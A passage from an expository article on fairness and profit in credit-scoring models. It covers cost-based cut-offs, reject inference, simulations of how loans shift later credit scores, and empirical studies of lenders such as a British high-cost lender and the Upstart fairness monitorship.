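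| Reject option classification | Decisions | −8.6% | −30.7% | +75% |
| Equalized odds processor | Decisions | −16.2% | −59.7% | −11% |

The disparate impact remover raised AUC slightly but lowered profit by more than 10%. Platt scaling, which recalibrates the scores separately for each group, barely changed AUC but lowered profit by 27%. A lender that looked only at AUC would have missed both losses. The two measures may have diverged because profit depends on where the cut-off falls among the new scores, while AUC does not.

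Kozodoi and colleagues also plotted the best available combinations of profit and fairness on each data set. Reducing the gap to below 0.2 cost an average of 4.91% of the highest profit, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost.

A gap of 0.2 is still large, though. A bank would have this gap if it approved 90% of older repayers and 70% of younger ones, with the same difference among defaulters. The measure can also miss differences, because it adds the gaps among repayers and defaulters before dropping the sign. It would be zero if the bank approved young repayers 10 percentage points less often than older ones and young defaulters 10 points more often.

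The estimate of 4.91% may also be too low, because Kozodoi and colleagues selected the best combinations by their results on the test data, whereas a bank has to choose its model before it sees those results. The estimate is the profit lost by narrowing the gap in error rates, and the study did not measure whether this made borrowers better off.

### Moving the cut-off or training on costs

A lender whose accurate model earns too little can keep the model and move the cut-off, or train a model with the costs built in. Moving the cut-off is simpler and easy to repeat when interest rates or recoveries change. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) contrasts moving the cut-off with MetaCost, an algorithm that relabels each training case with the cheapest decision and then trains a new model on those labels. With MetaCost, the lender has to train the model again whenever the costs change.

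On the German data, moving the cut-off has a large effect on both accuracy and cost. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) used the 5-to-1 cost table supplied with the data. An ordinary model was right 72.0% of the time, and its mistakes cost 0.756 per applicant. Adjusting its decisions to the costs lowered its accuracy to 61.9% but also reduced the cost to 0.626.

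These figures imply that the share of applicants who got a loan and defaulted fell from about 12% to 6%, while the share who would have repaid but were refused rose from about 16% to 32%. Refusing everyone would cost the bank about 0.7 per applicant, so the more accurate set of decisions was worse for the bank than not lending at all.

Training on costs could do better if it changed the order of applicants as well as the cut-off. Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Decision*, tested this at U.S. Bank. They started with a model trained in the usual way to predict financial events, and then trained it further to maximize the expected value of its decisions. If the model gives probability q to an action such as blocking a card payment, that value is

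(1 − q) · (value of not acting) + q · (value of acting)

Both values are known for past cases, so cases with more money at stake affect training more. On its own, this objective would push every probability towards 0 or 1. Golgoon and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving far from the original model's probabilities.

On loans from a Czech bank, the extra training did not help. The ordinary model with a cost-based cut-off scored 23.4 per 1,000 decisions, while models given two versions of the extra training scored 23.2 and 22.9. But the assumed costs made it worthwhile to intervene on almost every loan, so how the models ranked the loans hardly mattered. The result is therefore weak evidence about lenders that refuse a substantial share of applicants.

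The extra training did help on 24.4 million simulated card payments, of which about 0.1% were fraudulent. The comparison also included three common methods for giving more weight to rare cases.

| Training | AUC | Value per 1,000 payments | Payments blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model, nothing blocked | – | 0.19 | 0% |
| Ordinary, with cost-based cut-off | 0.972 | 1.17 | 0.12% |
| Trained on the value of decisions | 0.973 | 1.26 | 0.14% |
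| Fraud cases repeated in the data | 0.984 | 0.06 | 1.6% |
| Mistakes on fraud weighted more | 0.985 | −0.76 | 2.4% |
| Hard cases weighted more | 0.983 | −28.8 | 31% |

The model trained on the value of decisions beat the ordinary model in all ten repetitions, by about $12 per 1,000 payments, although their AUCs were almost the same. The three methods with the highest AUC did worse than using no model. They ranked payments well but greatly overestimated the probability of fraud, so a cut-off based on costs blocked far too many legitimate payments. Recalibrating their scores might have solved much of the problem, but Golgoon and colleagues report recalibrated results only for the ordinary model.

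Outside credit, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) found that training on costs gave no consistent benefit on real data and a clear benefit only on synthetic data. These results mostly support Elkan's advice to apply costs when making the decision rather than when training the model. Training on costs is more promising when the stakes vary a lot between loans, or when the ordinary model ranks applicants poorly around the cut-off.

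### Applicants with no repayment record

All these comparisons lack repayment records for refused applicants, a problem researchers call selective labels. Like the German data, the Taiwanese credit card data in *Fairness in Credit Scoring* include only people a lender had already accepted.

Rejected applicants, whose repayment is not observed, can far outnumber borrowers. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the US online lender LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans that are recorded as repaid or defaulted. Of those loans, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all these applicants could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

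Equality of opportunity has the same problem, because calculating the share of would-be repayers who got a loan requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that equal approval rates can be checked without repayment records, and examines using a model to fill in missing repayment outcomes for measures that need them.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure the effect directly because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 accepted in the normal way. Monedo usually approved between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the random sample was representative, roughly 73% to 84% of those it refused would have fallen that far behind.

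A model's AUC among accepted applicants typically differed from its AUC in the random sample by 0.123, a large error for a model whose actual AUC was about 0.80. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.011 by including the refused applicants. They used the lender's existing scores to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, calculated AUC for all applicants, and averaged the results over many draws.

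They also tried to train better models by guessing the outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called reject inference. The last column below shows the share of bad loans among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom each model rated safest.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
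| Label them by a score cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Label a selected few in stages | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling by a score cut-off improved AUC but led to slightly more bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues' method, in the last row, improved AUC and reduced bad loans. It leaves out refused applicants who are very similar to accepted ones or very different from them, and labels only those for whom a simple model's predictions are most confident. It then retrains the main model and repeats the process until performance stops improving. In simulations, the method helped only when the lender approved fewer than about 20% of applicants.

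The profit estimates were based on an average loan of $375 and 17.33% interest, which came from US figures rather than Monedo's accounts. Better training raised the expected return by up to 2.07 percentage points, and better evaluation raised it by up to 5.67 points when the lender used it to decide how many applicants to approve. The benefit from better evaluation was largest when the lender lost 40% to 80% of the loan in a default. Better evaluation made no difference when the loss was below 30% or near 100%, because under every evaluation method the lender would approve as many applicants as possible in the first case and as few as possible in the second.

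The size of the larger gain is uncertain because the study also reports it as $29.27 per loan when the lender loses half of a bad loan. That would be 7.8% of $375, which exceeds the stated maximum of 5.67 points.

Without randomly approved loans, a lender cannot tell whether such corrections work. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) revisits data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications; 169 of the accepted loans defaulted. It concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. It also cites 2026 work by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, in which repeated retraining with such methods could raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases that a model catches) collapsed.

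More data of the same kind may not help either. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved that a lender which learns only from the people it approves can end up with a worse cut-off rule than one which could observe everybody. If its first model wrongly refuses a group of profitable applicants, the lender never gets the repayment records that would correct the mistake. They propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Such a lottery would provide information, which is a different reason for using one from the argument about welfare gaps.

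That information can be expensive. At the interest rate assumed in the Monedo study, and if half of each bad loan is lost, a lender would lose about $80 on average for each randomly approved loan of $375, or around $158,000 for all 1,967. It could reduce the cost by holding the lottery only among applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn little about applicants well below it.

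## Simulations in which loans change borrowers' later credit scores

The studies described so far judged each lending rule on a fixed set of applicants. But repaying a loan usually raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so the lender faces a different population when borrowers apply again. A Pareto front computed from past records, like the one for the German loans, does not account for these changes. Over time, a rule on that front can be worse for both the lender and the borrowers than a more generous rule.

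Researchers use artificial applicants to simulate how loans change borrowers' later credit scores, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different lending rule. Most of the simulations start from the same US credit records.

### The credit records

The records come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). TransUnion, a US credit bureau, supplied the files and scores of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 2003. An update 18 months later showed who had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment. Information on race came mainly from Social Security records. For each group, the simulations use only the number of people with each score and the share of them who kept up their payments. On a scale where the median person scores 50, the average score was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people.

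About 20% of people in the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. People new to credit, for whom a first loan might matter most, are therefore largely missing. The files also have no direct information on lenders' losses or borrowers' income and wealth, so researchers always have to assume the cost of a default in these simulations.

A bigger problem is that the simulations count someone who stops paying an old credit card as having defaulted on the new loan. The Federal Reserve found that 28% of people had a serious problem on at least one account within 18 months, but only 3.4% of new accounts went bad, excluding types such as student loans and medical debts. This difference can reverse a lending decision. At the score of 620 that Hardt and colleagues discussed, a lender that needs an 83% chance of repayment to break even would refuse an applicant based on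 her 82% chance of having no serious problem on any account, but approve her based on her 98% chance of repaying the new loan. The 98% figure is probably too high for applicants in general because it describes people whom some lender had already approved.

### How more loans can lower a group's scores

This line of research began with Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. On a scale from 300 to 850, they assumed that a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, and that a refusal changes nothing. If she repays with probability p, the expected change in her score is

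75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two thirds.

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that gets a loan, and call the result the outcome curve. In group B from the earlier two-group example, approving only the top level, 30% of the group, raises the group's average score by 19.1 points. Approving the top two levels, 70% of the group, raises it by 22.1 points. Approving everybody raises it by only 4.1 points, because borrowers with a 40% chance of repaying lose 60 points each on average. The curve peaks where the last borrower approved has a two-thirds chance of repaying. It falls below zero once the average chance among all approved borrowers is less than two thirds.

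Measured by score changes, a default is twice as bad for the borrower as a repaid loan is good. Under the borrower values used so far, it was only about half as bad. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying therefore gains from a loan under the earlier values but loses 37.5 points on average under the score changes. The two measures disagree for every applicant with a repayment probability between 0.3125 and 0.667. Credit records can't show which measure is closer to the truth, because a score doesn't account for what the borrower did with the money.

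Liu and colleagues then compared three lenders on the credit records, using a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. The first maximized profit alone. The second had to satisfy equality of opportunity, and the third had to satisfy demographic parity, which requires approving the same share of all applicants in each group, including those who would default.

When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Refusing many white applicants would have been expensive, so the lender equalized approval rates mostly by approving more Black applicants, including many who were likely to lose points. Equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay, required fewer additional loans. Under that rule, Black borrowers' scores were expected to rise by about as much as under profit maximization.

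When a default cost ten times the gain from a repaid loan, none of the three policies lowered Black borrowers' average score. The lender approved fewer people in both groups, so even equal approval rates kept lending to Black borrowers below the level at which their average score would fall. A lender this strict also refuses many people whose scores a loan would raise, so a fairness requirement has more room to help. At 10% interest, a ratio of ten means the lender loses all of a bad loan, and a ratio of four means it loses 40%. Demographic parity therefore lowered Black borrowers' average score in the case where the lender recovered more of its money, because smaller losses on defaults lead a lender to approve more people.

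The ratio also matters for profit maximization. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing lender cannot lower a group's average score if the lender's break-even repayment probability is above two-thirds, the probability at which a loan leaves the borrower's expected score unchanged. Both of their lenders meet this condition, with break-even probabilities of 0.80 and 0.91. The lender that Gupta and colleagues assumed for the German data breaks even at about 0.09, so the guarantee would not apply to it.

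Equality of opportunity can also lead to harmful lending if the disadvantaged group is small enough. It can even reduce lending to that group if the group's repayers already had the higher approval rate. Liu and colleagues instead suggest limiting how much profit the lender may give up and, within that limit, choosing the rule that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most. With their numbers, the lender would approve applicants with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying, stopping earlier if it reached the profit limit. This works only if the assumed score changes are about right.

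### When a more generous rule also earns more

Liu and colleagues stopped after the scores had changed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, sent the changed applicants back to the lender. Valera also worked on the German test with Gupta, and the new study asks whether the best compromises on old data remain good ones after the lender has used them:

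1. Choose a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1. Find the cut-offs for the two groups that minimize (1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness among the original applicants.
2. Approve and refuse applicants with these cut-offs, and change their scores according to the outcomes.
3. Apply the same cut-offs to the changed applicants and measure the lender's loss and unfairness again.
4. Repeat for other weights and compare the results.

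Every rule in the comparison is Pareto-optimal on the original data. One rule dominates another after deployment if it is at least as good on both measures in step 3 and better on one.

In the main experiments, every refusal counts as the same amount of harm to an applicant, and an approval counts as no harm. The Rawlsian planner therefore aims to lower the refusal rate of whichever group is refused more often, and the egalitarian planner aims to narrow the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. Neither planner directly counts the harm of a default.

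A lender could gain from approving more people if repaying one loan makes borrowers more likely to repay the next. The lender that earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 50 on a default breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 5/6. If it refuses her, her score cannot rise, so it expects no profit from her next time either. If it approves her and she repays, her chance of repaying another loan might rise to 90%.

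- **She repays (probability 5/6):** the lender approves her again and expects to earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- **She defaults (probability 1/6):** her score falls, and the lender refuses her next time and earns nothing.

The first loan breaks even on average, and the expected profit from the second is 5/6 × 4 = 3.33. In general, if c is the break-even probability, L the loss on a default and p⁺ the chance of repaying after one successful loan, the later gain from approving this applicant is

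L × (p⁺ − c)

The lender's gain is positive whenever repaying makes the borrower a better risk. The formula does not include the size of the score drop after a default, because the lender can avoid a borrower who has become a bad risk, but the borrower still has the lower score.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if this condition holds for the disadvantaged group and the planner is Rawlsian, there is a positive fairness weight below which every rule is worse than a fairer one. The fairer rule approves more applicants from the disadvantaged group, some of whom become profitable customers, and the higher of the two groups' refusal rates does not rise.

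The comparison leaves out the profit from the first round of loans. This omission does not matter for very small reductions in the cut-off, because lending to applicants just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing. But the cost rises as the lender lowers the cut-off further, so a large reduction could increase profit in the second round and still lose money over both rounds.

The proof needs two more conditions when the planner is egalitarian. First, the lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged group, because this planner may close the gap partly by refusing more people from the advantaged group, which loses the lender some good future customers. Second, the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged group, since the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

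### Results for the credit records

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, as in the example above, and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. With a Rawlsian planner, they tried three values for the points a borrower gained by repaying. The second column gives the repayment probability above which a loan raises a borrower's score on average.

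| Points gained by repaying | Borrower's score rises on average above | Fairer rules beat all weights below | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 37.5 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 550 |

The profit-maximizing cut-off for Black applicants was about 655 in all three cases. The cut-offs are more informative than the weights, which depend on how Valdrighi and colleagues scaled the two objectives. In the middle row, both sides did better after deployment when the lender lowered the cut-off for Black applicants by about 75 points and kept the cut-off for white applicants the same.

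It is less certain that the new borrowers gained. The lender breaks even at 0.83, so it would refuse some applicants whose scores a loan would raise. In the first row, however, these are only the applicants between 0.80 and 0.83, and a large reduction in the cut-off could also reach people below 0.80, whose scores a loan would not raise. Approving them would still count as an improvement, because the planner considers only refusals.

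The starting point also favours the result. The profit-maximizing cut-off was about 600 for white applicants and higher for Black applicants, who had repaid less often at the same score. A lender that had to use one cut-off for everybody would probably set it near 600, because so many applicants are white, and would then already approve more Black applicants than the rule in the first row does.

With an egalitarian planner, the lender also raised the cut-off for white applicants, to about 700 when the weight on fairness was near 0.4. It lost more by refusing white applicants than it gained by approving more Black applicants, and its later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. The argument that neglecting fairness hurts everybody therefore depends on a planner who wants to help the worse-off group without holding back the other.

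### When defaults make a lender more accurate

The result changes in a disturbing way if the lender's objective is accuracy. Suppose a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, so the cut-off is 0.5 for both accuracy and profit. Suppose also that an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which would stay the same if she repaid and fall to 20% if she defaulted.

| First decision | Average chance of repaying next time | Accuracy next time | Expected profit next time |
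|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approve | 35% | 65% | 0 |

If the lender refuses the borrower, its next decision about her will be right only 50% of the time. If it approves her and she defaults, it can refuse her next time and be right 80% of the time. The average of 80% and 50% is 65%. The first loan made the lender more accurate because it harmed the borrower, and the lender earned nothing from the added accuracy.

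When the gain from a repaid loan equals the loss from a default, accuracy and profit rank all lending rules in the same order on fixed data, where the lender's decisions cannot change how many applicants would default. Once loans affect borrowers, the lender can raise its accuracy by increasing the number of people who would default. An accurate rule may no longer be profitable, even if the gain and the loss are equal.

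Valdrighi and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation on the credit records, which assumed that scores fell by 150 points after a default and never rose. They ran it once for a lender judged by accuracy and once for a lender judged by profit, with equal stakes, so the cut-offs and refusal rates were identical. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay. The lender judged by profit never earned more than it did with a weight of zero. The lender judged by accuracy became more accurate, so a somewhat fairer rule looked better for everyone when measured by accuracy and refusal rates.

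The same problem arises in less extreme cases. If repaying raised the applicant's chance from 50% to 60% instead of leaving it unchanged, approving her would raise later accuracy by 20 percentage points, with only 5 coming from her improvement after repaying and 15 from her decline after a default. A lender that looked only at its accuracy could not distinguish the two.

Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a stricter lender could look better on equality of opportunity, too, while its applicants become worse off. This measure counts a refusal as harmful only if the applicant would have repaid. If being refused damages people's finances more than a default would, some of them will no longer be able to repay, and the measure will stop counting their refusals.

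### What the assumed score changes leave out

All these results depend on a few simplifying assumptions. A borrower gains the same number of points whether she repays a small loan or a large one. A borrower whose score rises then repays as reliably as everybody else with that score, although her income may not have changed. There is only one lender, so a refused applicant cannot borrow elsewhere and a borrower whose score has improved cannot leave for a cheaper loan. Approving applicants at random can test whether a loan changes later repayment, which cannot be determined from the credit records.

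The assumption that a refused applicant's score never rises is particularly doubtful. The Federal Reserve found that 71% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a higher score 18 months later, compared with 23% of those in the highest tenth. Old problems eventually drop out of a credit file, and people recover from job loss or illness. Suppose the applicant at the break-even point would reach a 90% chance of repaying without a loan. The lender would then expect to earn 4 from her next time if it refused her now, rather than 3.33 if it approved her, so the condition for a gain would fail.

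This objection may be weaker for Black people, the group that matters most in the simulation. Most Black people had rising scores only in the lowest tenth, while most white people did in each of the lowest seven tenths. The Federal Reserve's figures also combine people who received new loans with people who did not, so they cannot show what happens after a refusal.

These simulations also hold the set of applicants constant, although people who expect a refusal may stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) lets application rates change over many rounds in a simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from US census data. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The lender uses a learning algorithm that accounts for these effects.

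| Lender's objective | Total profit, millions | Final wealth gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 |

The lender equalized men's and women's true positive rates early on, and the penalty for unequal rates then stopped affecting its decisions. Men started out wealthier and applied four times as often, so they received four times as many loans per person, and women gradually stopped applying. Equality of opportunity held among applicants, but the wealth gap remained almost as large as under profit maximization. Closing the wealth gap cost the lender about a third of its profit.

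When the lender tried to raise the true positive rate of whichever group had the lower one, it kept 90% of the maximum profit, but the typical wealth gap between men and women may have been as large as under profit maximization. Palit and colleagues report an average gap of only 208, with a standard deviation of 1,329 over ten runs. That standard deviation would be impossible if the gaps were never negative, so runs in which men were ahead probably cancelled out runs in which women were.

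Borrowers in this simulation lose nothing when they default, so a loan can never make them poorer. This favours the wealth-based rule, which gave loans to almost everybody, and rules out the overlending that Liu and colleagues found. The result also depends on the learning algorithm. With a standard algorithm that ignored applicants' reactions, the same penalty for unequal wealth left a gap of 745, and the lender earned only 0.37 million.

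### Fairness when the lender sees only its own borrowers

Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the lender knows the repayment rate at every score, including for people it refuses. Real lenders don't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by the same three researchers, examines what happens when the lender has to learn without those outcomes. If the lender checks equality of opportunity only among the applicants it approved, it will always find perfect equality. Every repayer among them received a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% for both groups, however the lender treated the applicants it refused.

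The researchers tested their method in a lending simulation with credit scores from 1 to 10, where a repayment raises the score by one and a default lowers it by one. A default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lower of the two ratios that Liu and colleagues used. The method predicts the missing outcomes for refused applicants. These predictions would be least reliable for applicants who differ greatly from those the lender has approved before, so the method penalizes rules that refuse such people. In practice, this means the lender has to keep approving some riskier applicants.

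| How the lender deals with fairness | Average gap in true positive rates | Final balance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores it | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Checks approved applicants only (three methods) | 0.30–0.41 | 1,627–1,630 |
| Knows everybody's true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| Predicts the missing outcomes | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The three methods that checked only approved applicants left gaps about as large as when the lender ignored fairness, even though two were designed for long-term fairness and the third for obeying constraints in general. Predicting the missing outcomes nearly closed the gap but greatly reduced the lender's earnings, which fell from about 625 to 246 if the balances include the 1,000 with which each lender started, as they appear to.

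This is consistent with the finding that a fairer rule can earn more, which concerns small fairness weights and applicants close to the break-even point. Here, the lender had to keep the gap below 0.05. It also bore the cost of learning riskier applicants' repayment rates, which the lender in that finding knew from the start.

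## Records of working lenders: objectives, fairness searches and the law

Researchers choose what a simulated lender maximizes, but a working lender has to judge its staff and models by something it can measure soon after making a loan, and that measure can differ from profit. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender that rewarded its loan examiners for avoiding early defaults, although most differences in profit between borrowers came from later borrowing. They estimated that the examiners held immigrants and older people to a stricter standard than profit justified.

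### Early defaults and long-run profit

The lender had 24 branches and made unsecured loans of £200 to £2,000, usually for less than six months, at annual interest rates averaging about 600%. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top up their loan to the original amount. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

Examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number of defaults in the first few months. More than 60% of examiners left within six months, so the lender could hardly have based their pay on results that took a year or two to appear.

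The lender assigned new applicants to examiners by rotation, matching immigrants with examiners of the same background. Because some examiners were more lenient than others, the profit from borderline applicants could be measured. Suppose a lenient examiner lends to 70 out of 100 applicants and the loans earn £18,000, while a strict one lends to 60 out of 100 similar applicants and the loans earn £15,000. The ten extra borrowers brought in £3,000, or £300 each. This calculation doesn't require knowing how refused applicants would have repaid, but it assumes that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one approves.

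Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. The table shows their estimates for borderline applicants.

| Group | Long-run profit per borrower | Default on first loan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Native-born | £197 | 45% |
| Immigrant | £767 | 43% |
| Younger | £340 | 50% |
| Older | £688 | 35% |
| Men | £171 | 51% |
| Women | £161 | 43% |

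An examiner who cared only about long-run profit would approve applicants from every group down to the same expected profit. The £570 gap between immigrants and native-born applicants therefore suggests that immigrants faced a higher bar. None of the differences in default is statistically significant, which is consistent with examiners applying the same early-default standard to everyone. But those estimates are imprecise, and the default rate of borderline immigrants could plausibly have been anywhere from 25 percentage points lower than that of native-born applicants to 20 points higher.

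Comparing stricter examiners with more lenient ones gives better evidence about their objective. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused an additional 8.5% of all applicants compared with the most lenient fifth. Dobbie and colleagues compared the results of these extra refusals with the results of using a credit score or a machine learning model to refuse the same number. They trained one version of the model to predict profit and another to predict default, and each column of the table uses the matching version.

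| Who chose the extra refusals | Profit per applicant | Default rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stricter examiners | −£29 | −2.3 points |
| Credit score the lender bought | +£9 | −0.5 points |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | +£33 | −3.9 points |
| Model with all the data | +£38 | −4.8 points |

The stricter examiners reduced defaults but lost money, and they did worse on profit than a lender refusing applicants at random. The model that did not use nationality, age or gender achieved most of the possible improvement, so the lender could have earned more without treating groups differently.

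This comparison uses the actual outcomes of people who borrowed from the most lenient examiners. To estimate the profit from replacing the examiners altogether, Dobbie and colleagues had to fill in profits for people who never borrowed. They made the stronger assumption that the model's predictions for these people were exactly right. Under that assumption, the lender would have earned £163 more per applicant at the margin, which they report as a 61% increase, and £55 more per applicant overall, or 21%. Both percentages appear to be relative to the average profit of £267 per borrower. Relative to the average of £177 per applicant, £55 would be a 31% gain.

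Moving the cut-off was enough in the two-group example because every repaid loan earned the same amount. It would not be enough at the British lender, where some people who were likely to miss early payments were also likely to become profitable long-term customers. Even a perfect estimate of early default would rank them too low, so the lender would need to predict a different outcome.

More profit may also have come at the borrowers' expense. The profit measure is everything a borrower paid minus everything the lender handed over, before deducting the lender's costs. A profit of £767 therefore means that the borrower paid £767 more than she received. She may still have gained, for example if the loan prevented an eviction, but the records don't show whether she did. Dobbie and colleagues did not estimate borrower welfare and say the effects of high-cost credit on it are largely unknown.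 Their results show that two of the lender's measures conflict, but not whether refusing applicants harmed them.

### Who gains when prediction improves

Better prediction could reduce these conflicts, since a perfect model would leave no disputed cases, but it may not benefit every group equally. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine learning models of default on US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine learning models.

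This could happen because a flexible model finds more complicated relationships between, say, income and default, or because it infers an applicant's race from other information. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to flexibility. They based their default predictions on real mortgages, but their finding that machine learning widens differences in interest rates comes from a model of how lenders would compete and set prices.

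Credit scores also predict default less accurately for some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to property records and tested how well a widely used score predicted default among mortgage applicants. The score's AUC, the ranking measure discussed earlier, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants. To include applicants whom mortgage lenders had refused, Blattner and Nelson looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

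Training a separate model for each group barely reduced the difference. About half of it came from these applicants' credit files, which often covered few loans or few years, or recorded past defaults. A lender can't fix that with a better algorithm. Refusals may also prolong the problem, because someone who can't borrow doesn't build a repayment record.

Whether a noisy score leads to more refusals depends on the cost of default. In each of two invented groups, half the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 65% chance. The score separates the two halves in the first group, but gives everyone in the second group the average of 80%.

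| Loss on default, at 10% interest | Break-even probability | Approved, clear score | Approved, noisy score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of loan | 0.833 | 50% | 0% |
| 30% of loan | 0.75 | 50% | 100% |

In the first row, the lender refuses reliable applicants, and in the second it approves applicants on whom it loses money. Both scores are calibrated, so the approval rates differ only because one score is more informative than the other.

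To estimate the effect on real mortgages, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender that combines a credit score with other information about each applicant. Banks tended to lend more generously before regulators' examinations, and the researchers used this timing to learn about people near the margin of approval. In their model, the standard deviation of the error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise for both groups would have cut the differences between them in approval rates and lending mistakes by up to half.

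That last estimate relies more on modeling assumptions than the measured differences in AUC do. It assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, and it leaves out how lenders set interest rates. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would have gone to people who met the lender's own standards but had been wrongly refused. A more precise score would have served the lender's interests too, at least for those loans.

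A lender could instead compensate for a noisy score with a lower cut-off. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, using credit files from 2000 to 2021. With one cut-off for everybody, people who would not default were about 6 percentage points less likely to pass if they lived in a low- or moderate-income neighbourhood. A lower cut-off for those neighbourhoods could remove most of the gap, but it also let through more people who later defaulted. Combining it with a more sophisticated model made that increase smaller.

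These are classifications of past credit files rather than actual loan decisions. Meursault and colleagues counted a person as a defaulter if any account fell at least 90 days behind within two years, and they did not calculate profit or borrower welfare. Whether the additional approvals would have been worthwhile depends on the same unknown gains and losses as in the German data.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

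Lenders looking for fairer models usually train many candidates, for example by dropping variables or penalizing group differences. They then weigh each candidate's AUC, a measure of predictive performance, against its adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants for their race, so they often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

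The search can begin with individual variables. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, start from a measure that credit modellers have long used to choose variables, called information value. If g and b are the shares of repayers and defaulters in each category of a variable, then

information value = Σ (g − b) · ln(g / b)

If 60% of repayers and 30% of defaulters own their homes, home ownership has an information value of 0.38, which is high. Sudjianto and Burakov apply the same formula to protected groups. If 50% of one group and 40% of another own their homes, the result is only 0.04, so home ownership predicts default well but is only weakly related to group membership. They compute a Pareto front between the two kinds of information. Neither measure includes the cost of a default or the value of a loan to the borrower.

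The best-documented fairness search concerned Upstart, a US company whose models assess loan applicants for partner banks using education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart quoted a graduate of a historically Black university a more expensive loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Later that year, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model.

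Relman Colfax published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The firm compared approvals and prices across groups, found that Black applicants had a lower approval rate, and looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap. The firm and the lender disagreed about how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up for such a model, and about how to treat differences in accuracy that might be due to chance. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this.

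The dispute is hard to settle on accuracy alone, because the same small loss of accuracy could be expensive for one lender and harmless for another. Comparing expected profits would at least have related the disagreement to the lender's business needs, though the profit estimates would also have been uncertain.

Profit is also an incomplete test. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a formal definition based only on the lender's needs and the difference between groups can favour a model that leaves consumers worse off, including the disadvantaged group.

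The two-group example, with a default loss of 50, illustrates this. The lender first approves the top two levels in both groups. It then switches to a model that identifies only half of group A's safest applicants, and it approves that half and group B's top level.

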